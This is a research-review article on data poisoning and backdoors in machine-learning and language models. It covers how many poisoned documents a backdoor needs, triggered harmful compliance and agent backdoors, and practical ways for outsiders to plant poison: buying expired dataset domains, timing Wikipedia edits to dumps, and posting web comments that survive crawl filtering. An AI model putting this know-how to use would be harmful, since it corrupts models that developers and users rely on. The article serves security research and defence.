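A backdoor attack trains the model to follow a rule for inputs that rarely appear in clean data, so few clean examples contradict the rule. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, and the training set may contain thousands of correctly labeled examples of such inputs.

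Lu and colleagues measured how hard it is to lower a classifier's accuracy when the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. They modelled poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training, and used a second neural network to generate the poison in bulk. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.95% to 89.41%. Crafting the poison took 162 hours on eight GPUs. Simply flipping labels, with the same amount of poison, lowered accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of neural networks by only about 0.1 percentage points.

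The 3% budget is more than 300 times the poison rate at which Chen and colleagues planted their backdoor. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the attacker has to poison a far larger share of the data for a less useful result, since a developer who tests the model would probably notice a 5.5-point drop in accuracy. With larger budgets, the damage didn't grow in proportion, and the loss of accuracy stayed well below the share of poisoned data.

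Experiments on simpler models can make this kind of attack look more dangerous than it is. In Lu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, flipping labels at the 3% budget lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for logistic regression and 0.01 points for a convolutional neural network. Poison crafted against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.27 points, about a quarter of the drop from poison designed for that network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses small-scale tests. It covers label flipping and backdoors on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, with attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. Such tests are easy to reproduce, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that label-flipping damage measured on these models will overstate the damage to a deep network.

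## How much poisoned data does an attack on a language model need?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues later tested whether the percentage matters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### Why large models looked safe

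Developers train larger models on more data. A common rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. If an attack needs 0.1% of the tokens, the amount of poisoned data it needs grows in proportion to the model's size. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is about 6 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues planted. Few outsiders could publish that much unnoticed, so the assumption that attacks need a fixed percentage of the data implied that the largest models were the safest.

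Experiments disagree on whether larger models are harder to poison. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's LLaMA model to classify emotions in text. For similar attack success, the 13-billion-parameter version needed at least 5% of its training data to be poisoned, and the 30-billion version at least 10%. The paper attributes this to larger models needing more data to memorise a backdoor. However, Bowen and colleagues (2024) found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

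These studies couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same number of tokens, and that earlier work on post-training hadn't examined what happens when the mix of clean and poisoned data changes.

### 250 documents at every model size

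Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They trained four model sizes on the standard 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran each setting with three random seeds.

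Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers tested no amounts in between, so the minimum for this backdoor lies between 100 and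 250 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

for the 13-billion-parameter model. The table compares this budget with the older assumption for each of the standard runs.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
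|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, while more clean data might dilute the poison, so the number of poisoned examples needed could have stayed constant because these two effects happened to cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual data help to rule this out. They varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and the attack was about equally strong in all of them.

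The backdoor also developed at a similar point in each run, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, for example, a small and a large model had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, and the trigger had a similar effect on both.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a bigger training set gives the attacker more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents needed barely changes. Their experiments support the claim about the number of documents, but how many more places an outsider gets depends on where the developer finds the extra data. More web pages would probably help the attacker, while licensed books wouldn't.

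### What makes the count go up or down

Training from scratch is expensive, so the researchers tested further variations by resuming training from saved checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. The backdoor in these tests makes the model switch from English to German, which is harder than producing gibberish because the model has to keep writing coherent text.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the poisoning rate. At rates between 0.1% and 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. Earlier training on clean data didn't protect the model either. Attacks that started from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through Pythia's original training needed the same amount of poison when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was the same.

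But concentrating the poison in fewer batches made it less efficient. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch of examples, and each batch here held 1,024. When poison filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive adjustments, so extra poisoned examples in the same batch are partly wasted. In the checkpoint experiment, the poisoned batches contained only poison, and the attack took about four of them, or roughly 4,000 examples, to work well. So the number needed isn't always 250, even for simple backdoors. The effect of concentration probably matters little to an outsider whose documents end up scattered across a huge dataset.

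Training on clean data after the poison slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers trained three models that had learned the backdoor almost perfectly for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell at different speeds, depending on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but three cases are too few to say which mixture lasts longest. In another run, the poisoned model sometimes also switched language on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected these mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to discover by accident.

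### Counts in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. The training set combined ordinary instructions, poisoned examples in which the model complied with harmful requests, and an equal number in which it refused harmful requests without the trigger. When the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack success rate.

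The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took more poisoned examples to make this model answer harmful requests, and the researchers couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. For the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

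The researchers also searched for formulas that fit these results. For Llama they found

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant, *β* has to grow only as the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds between three and four poisoned examples to the attacker's bill. The formula for the Pythia experiments doesn't contain *n* at all. Many other formulas would fit the same data, as the researchers warn, so these are poor guides to datasets far outside the tested range.

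Training settings, which an attacker usually doesn't control, changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more than dataset size did. On GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data, which an attacker also doesn't usually control, mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came first in Llama's training data, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but much less well if the learning rate shrank during training.

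Other fine-tuning studies suggest that adding more poisoned examples soon brings little benefit to the attacker. In *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, 100 poisoned examples made a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model answer harmful requests 83% of the time. With 400 examples the rate was 88%, and most of that increase had come by 200 examples.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to teach a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Poisoned examples alone give the model no way to separate the trigger from the other features they share. The clean examples have all of those features except the trigger, so they isolate it as the cue for the unusual behaviour. The effect appeared in language models and in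 an image classifier. The refusals in the Llama experiment may have had a similar effect, since there was one for every poisoned example. A developer who adds clean data to dilute suspected poison could therefore make the backdoor more reliable.

More complicated behaviour probably takes more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent take hidden actions, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. It found that the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and never took hold with fewer than 750. That number isn't directly comparable with the 50 to 90 for language switching, because the models and training methods differ.

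### How far the 250 figure carries over

Souly and colleagues class gibberish as a trivial behaviour to plant, because the trigger only has to make the model's normal output collapse. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that their result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach one of the most capable current models to steal data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since planted agent backdoors during pretraining, though one of its designs had a low average success rate.

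The 72 models also went through no post-training, which a smaller test suggests could remove some backdoors. The researchers took models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia. This resembles safety training, in which the developer knows what behaviour to discourage but not what triggers it. Such training would presumably help less against behaviour the developer hadn't thought of. Zhang and colleagues report that a gibberish backdoor survived two common forms of post-training.

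The study is also limited in scale. Its largest run used 260 billion tokens, so applying the result to a training set of 10 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of nearly 40. At that size, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the tokens. The trend across the tested sizes gives no sign that the attack would stop working, but the study included no model large enough to check. Many developers also train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the experiments tested no ratio above 40.

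Finally, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. An outsider would have to publish more than 250 documents if crawlers missed or filters removed any of them. If one in ten got through, the outsider would have to publish 2,500.

### What theory predicts

Clean data rarely contradicts a backdoor, which may be why adding more of it has so little effect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a related result for a very small classifier, giving exactly how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must shift the input, when the attacker poisons a fraction *π* of one class. If the classifier can only reweight fixed features, the required strength grows as *π*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required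 strength grows only as *π*<sup>−1/4</sup>, and the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong. Experiments on small image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn features.

They offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count. The theory explains why extra clean data hinders the attacker so little, but it doesn't derive a near-constant count, because the required trigger strength still depends on the poison rate. With a fixed number of poisoned examples and 20 times as much clean data, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong.

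For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the poison rate matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much a model's performance on clean text suffers at a given rate. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with different shares of poisoned tokens and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. With *ε* as the poison rate and *P* as perplexity on clean text, the damage roughly followed a power law:

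$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If the trained model changed smoothly as the poison rate rose from zero, *a* should in theory generally equal 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. A much simpler regression problem, in which each training example carries information about just one parameter, illustrates how that can happen. In this problem, rare examples with extreme values carry much of the useful signal, and the learner limits how much influence any one example can have. A looser limit keeps more of the signal but also lets in more of the poison.

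When the number of clean examples per parameter is limited, one poisoned example can outweigh them and corrupt the parameter it affects. At low poison rates, the share of parameters affected is roughly the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of parameters, so a fixed number of poisoned examples does less damage to a larger model. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, the damage depends on the poison rate *ε* and scales as *ε*<sup>*q*/(*q*+2)</sup>, where a smaller *q* means that extreme values are more common. When clean data is plentiful for every parameter, it averages out the poison, and the damage depends on the rate alone, scaling as *ε*<sup>2−2/*q*</sup>. For *q* = 2, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth when clean data is limited and to a hundredth when it is plentiful.

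These predictions don't conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues, because Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether a backdoor works. Their poisoned text contained triggers, but they measured only performance on clean text. They also used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies.

The regression also isn't a language model, so the authors use additional assumptions about how training proceeds to connect their theory to real training runs. In those runs, both *C* and *a* increased with model size at the end of the planned training and drifted as training went on, so no single exponent describes every model. The authors warn that the law may not hold at very small poison rates, and an attack with 250 documents has an extremely small one.

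### False facts without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to spread false information may not need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that planted false medical information in a popular training dataset (*Nature Medicine*, 2025; summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation equal to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8% when the researchers gave the model adversarial prompts. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. Eric Oermann, the NYU Langone neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, attributes the weakness to language models' heavy reliance on unverified data.

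The false-knowledge attack poisons about six times as large a share of the training data as the 250-document backdoor attack on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the two attacks have different effects. False knowledge needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject, but it has to compete with accurate text. It therefore makes harmful answers more frequent, whereas a successful backdoor gives the attacker fairly reliable control over the model's responses to particular inputs.

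The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor may not apply to false facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed a fact-filled dataset into ordinary web text in different proportions. Models recalled none of the facts until the dataset's share of the mix passed a threshold, which varied with model size. The experiment had no attacker, and the facts were ones the models were meant to learn, but the result suggests that the share of the data can affect whether a model learns a fact even when it hardly affects whether a model learns a triggered response.

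An attack's success probably depends on how much of the text about its subject is poisoned, rather than how much of the whole training set is. If a medical topic accounted for 0.01% of a training set, poison equal to 0.001% of the whole would be about a tenth as much text as everything else on the topic. Rarely discussed subjects should therefore be easier to poison than popular ones.

A defender can check a model's answers for false facts against a trusted source without knowing how the attack worked. Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks a model's output against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and that 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

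## Can an outsider plant data by buying domains or editing Wikipedia?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, instead measured whether an outsider could get it there. They found that an outsider could do so by buying expired web domains that image datasets still point to, or by editing Wikipedia just before its operators copy it.

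### Buying expired domains

LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the nonprofit LAION, would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION therefore publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the images downloads them from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues call their attack on such lists split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later downloader can see different images at the same address. It has five steps:

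1. The maintainer collects images and captions, filters them, and publishes the addresses and captions of those it keeps.
2. Some site owners stop paying for their domain names, which go back on sale.
3. The attacker buys expired domains that hosted many of the listed images.
4. The attacker puts new images at the old addresses.
5. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new images with the old captions.

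*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that ordinary site owners control only what their sites serve. But someone who buys an expired domain takes over addresses that the dataset's maintainer has already selected. The buyer can't change captions or add addresses to the dataset's list, but doesn't need to know when a victim will download the images or what model the victim will train.

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They excluded domains that speculators already held. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

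| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
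| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

(The first three rows are the parts of LAION-5B. The paper's text gives a range of 0.02–0.79% for the share buyable for $1,000, which doesn't match its own table.)

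An attacker on a small budget would start by buying the domains that host the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Larger budgets bring diminishing returns because the remaining domains host fewer images per dollar.

Older datasets have lost more of their domains, so a larger share of them is for sale. But $1,000 buys only about 190 images in the older PubFig dataset, compared with about 200,000 in LAION-400M, so big, recent datasets are a better purchase for an attack that depends on the number of poisoned images.

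New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they collected first had expired before the release.

### Who was still downloading the images

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests to those domains for a year from August 2022. Carlini said in a talk about the work, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, that the purchases gave the team control of 0.01% of each dataset.

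The team's domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search crawlers and other visitors. The team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including at least one from each domain, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, this rule cut the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. By this measure, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the datasets in six months.

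The count leaves out people who split a download across several machines or took only a subset of a dataset, which is common with the largest datasets. But it may include people who never trained a model, since the logs don't show what anyone did with the images.

The team didn't serve any poisoned images. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, which the usual download programs skip, and a notice on each site offered the domain back to its former owner. They also looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed, a sign that someone else had already carried out the attack. They found one in CC-3M, owned by a speculator who served advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, so they checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

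### Whether the swapped images would affect a model

Carlini and Terzis had let their attacker write the captions. An attacker who can't do that can look for existing captions that contain the right word and buy the domains that host their images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 suitable captions whose images were on buyable domains, and replaced all of those images with one unrelated picture. The domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total. A CLIP model trained on the altered data gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures.

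They used the same method to try to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and it worked for nine. Each picture took up 0.00025% of the dataset, though all twenty attacks shared one training run.

This was the only model in the study whose behaviour changed, and the researchers had trained it themselves. They didn't poison anyone else's download, show harm to a model in use, or test the attack against a developer who cleans the images after downloading them. Removing duplicates would probably have eliminated most of the 1,000 copies of each picture, and checking that images match their captions might have caught others. The study therefore gives strong evidence that an outsider could have got poisoned data to people downloading the dataset, but weaker evidence about how it would have affected their models.

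### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets anyone edit most articles, but its editors remove about half of malicious edits within five minutes. The site forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and instead offers complete copies, called dumps, which developers use for training. A false edit that lasts only a few minutes can therefore reach a training set if the dump program copies the article during that time. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

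In 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made dumps of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress live. Several copies of the dump program ran in parallel, each processing its share of the articles in order of ID number. Each dump took most of a day, but the speed was nearly the same every time, so an attacker could use the previous dump to estimate when the program would reach a given article and add false text just before then. Editors might soon remove the text from the article, but it would stay in the dump permanently.

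The dumps don't record when the program copied each article. Carlini and colleagues estimated these times from which edits a dump included and which it had just missed. Their estimates were at most 27 minutes off on average, and most predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes. Adding the two errors, they assumed that an attacker could make an edit within an hour of the right time. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

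To estimate how often the attack would succeed, they calculated, in slightly simplified notation,

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\text{rev}}(i,a)\big)\cdot b(i,a)$$

where *D* is the set of articles and *a* is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted time. The term *p*<sub>rev</sub> is the probability that editors revert the edit to article *i* before the dump program gets there, and *b* is 1 if the edit comes before the program and 0 if it comes too late. Editing earlier lowers the risk of missing the dump but gives editors more time to notice. With the best choice of *a*, the result was 6.5%.

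The 6.5% figure is an average success rate, the share of edits that would end up in the dump if an attacker edited every article once. Later work, such as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), cites it instead as the proportion of English Wikipedia that an attacker can modify. To get 250 altered articles into a dump at that rate, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits in less than a day. The estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on editing speed or its bans on vandals, which Carlini and colleagues say would probably keep an attacker below 6.5%.

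An attack on a few chosen articles is more plausible, because the attacker can try again after a reversion or choose pages that few editors watch. The estimate is also cautious in some ways. It assumes the least favourable dump time wherever the true time is uncertain, and it covers only edits that someone reverts. A believable falsehood that no editor notices will get into the dump no matter when the attacker adds it.

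The team repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions. The estimated success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may partly reflect the method, because editions with few edits provide little evidence of when the dump program copied each article.

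How much this matters depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining set. Multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily, and the multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia.

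As with the domains, the team didn't carry out the attack, because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia articles to see how quickly editors reacted. Their reversion times come from old edit comments. They assumed that each reversion removed the edit immediately before it, which can make reversions look faster than they were.

### What the defences cost

A maintainer can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anything in the file changes. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match, including images that a site has only resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who enforced the check would keep about a third of the dataset.

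Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the images. But Carlini and colleagues argue that these hashes wouldn't stop the attack, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match a given hash.

Hashes also protect only people whose software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

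Reviewers for a 2024 security conference objected that the paper's attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked those checks. Their reply is the better argument for judging whether a threat model is practical, because an attacker can exploit a missing check even when the fix is well known.

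Frontrunning needs a different defence, because a dump containing false text would still match its hash. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a false edit made at a random moment would be online for roughly a tenth of the dump period, and about 89.5% of targeted articles would be copied without the false text. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

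Wikimedia could also hold each dump back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A day's wait would remove 90% of malicious edits, compared with about 50% for a five-minute wait. Users would get slightly older text, and Wikimedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate material.

### Are these routes still open?

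Both routes seem to remain at least partly open. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, and so are LAION's hashes, because many users would rather have the extra images. Three more datasets of web addresses came out after the paper first appeared, none with hashes.

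LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to the study. It later used them to find links to known child abuse images and removed those links from a new version, Re-LAION-5B. It also says that comparing hashes keeps unchecked images out of training sets built from the list. But this works only for users who make the comparison, and it can't detect changes made before LAION computed the hashes. LAION had gathered the addresses from crawls up to September 2022, so if it computed the hashes from a fresh download, any image swapped between the crawl and that download would pass the check.

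Some researchers still download images from the list without a hash check. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 image-and-caption pairs from Re-LAION-5B and confirmed that each address was well formed and still had a file. An attacker's replacement image would pass both checks. The study compared the images with a model's output, so poison would have distorted its results without getting into a model. A developer who collected training images the same way would be exposed.

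LAION has continued to publish address lists, including one of 1.3 billion videos, which its *Projects* page says are on particular platforms. Buying expired domains is probably less useful against that list, because a large video platform is unlikely to let its domain lapse.

Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out, but its later changes to the dumps seem to have had other purposes. In January 2026 it cut them from two a month to one and began publishing a new set of files, according to a page on its task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). An attacker now has half as many chances a year, but the schedule is still predictable. The plan doesn't mention a random order or a waiting period. An earlier planning page, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of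 MW Content in XML* (2025), gives more dependable service as the reason for the new system.

The old system also still produces the "pages-articles" files, which contain the current text of every article and are used by corpus builders. Corpus Wrangler's *Downloading Wikipedia*, a guide for one corpus-building tool, describes how to fetch these files in pieces sorted by page ID. If the old program still copies articles in ID order, the 2022 method of predicting when it will copy each article should still work.

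The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to the new files. Wikimedia makes them from a table of current article versions that it updates once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). If each update copies every article as it stands at a fixed time, an attacker could time all their edits to that moment, which might be easier than predicting thousands of separate times. The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, which can be used to detect changes made to a file after Wikimedia created it, but not false text that was already in an article when it was copied.

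Developers can avoid the public schedule by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers copies on a schedule the customer chooses and a live feed of every change. An outsider would then struggle to predict when a particular developer will copy an article. But the live feed also includes malicious edits, so developers who use it have to apply the later corrections too.

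Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, which supplies far more of today's pretraining text than Wikipedia does. Ordinary web pages change all the time, so there is no trusted original to compare them with, and no community of editors checks them for false text.

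## Does planted content survive crawling and filtering?

Text on a page that Common Crawl visits has some chance of reaching a language model's training data, but developers discard most of what the crawler collects. For one open model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that rule-based filtering and deduplication cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. The developers then selected from these by quality. An outsider should therefore expect to lose nearly all the text they plant, and how much they have to plant depends on which pages the filters keep.

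### From web page to training document

Curation pipelines differ in detail and order, but most take steps like these.

1. A crawler requests each page and stores the HTML that the server returns. Common Crawl doesn't run the page's scripts, so it misses any text that a script would load in a reader's browser.
2. An extraction program converts the HTML to plain text and tries to leave out menus, notices and other clutter.
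3. Simple rules discard documents that come from blocked addresses, are too short, contain too many symbols or repeat themselves.
4. A language classifier discards documents in other languages. The pipeline for Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 model's training set, keeps a document only if the classifier gives it a probability above 65% of being English.
5. Deduplication removes copies.
6. A quality classifier, usually a small model trained on examples of good text, scores each document, and the developer keeps those above a threshold.
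7. Some developers then have a language model rewrite the text in cleaner prose.

For Olmo 3, deduplication removed 75% of the documents that had passed the earlier rules. The developers first deleted exact copies. They then used MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two texts overlap, to find near-identical documents, such as one article on several sites with different headers. Finally, they removed passages that recur across documents.

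Deduplication kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-identical ones. If someone plants a comment under an old article and the crawler later returns, the version with the comment may replace the clean one. But if the site owner then deletes the comment, another crawl may restore the clean version.

None of these steps checks whether a document is true. Graf and colleagues note that the filters score whole documents and that developers designed them to remove poor or unnatural writing, not attacks. A false comment under a well-written article is therefore more likely to pass because the article scores well.

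### The chance that a comment gets through

Graf and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would lose along the way by posting poison as comments on other people's pages. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, breaks the inclusion probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

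A page is injectable if the attacker can put text on it, and the text is captured if it survives crawling and extraction. The last factor is the chance that the page then passes curation.

To estimate the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To estimate the others, they replaced the existing comments in archived pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction tool and filters. The last column of the table applies the rates to a million attempts.

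| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is

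$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%$$

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To estimate how many attempts an attacker needs, divide the number of poisoned documents wanted in the training set by this probability. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, even if the true inclusion probability is somewhat lower.

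But the figure of 190,000 attempts greatly overstates how many comments the attacker has to post, because it counts pages picked at random from the crawl, and 96.6% of those have no comments. A program can skip them without posting anything. If we count only pages with comments, the attacker needs about 6,300 attempts (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), and fewer if they also avoid pages in other languages.

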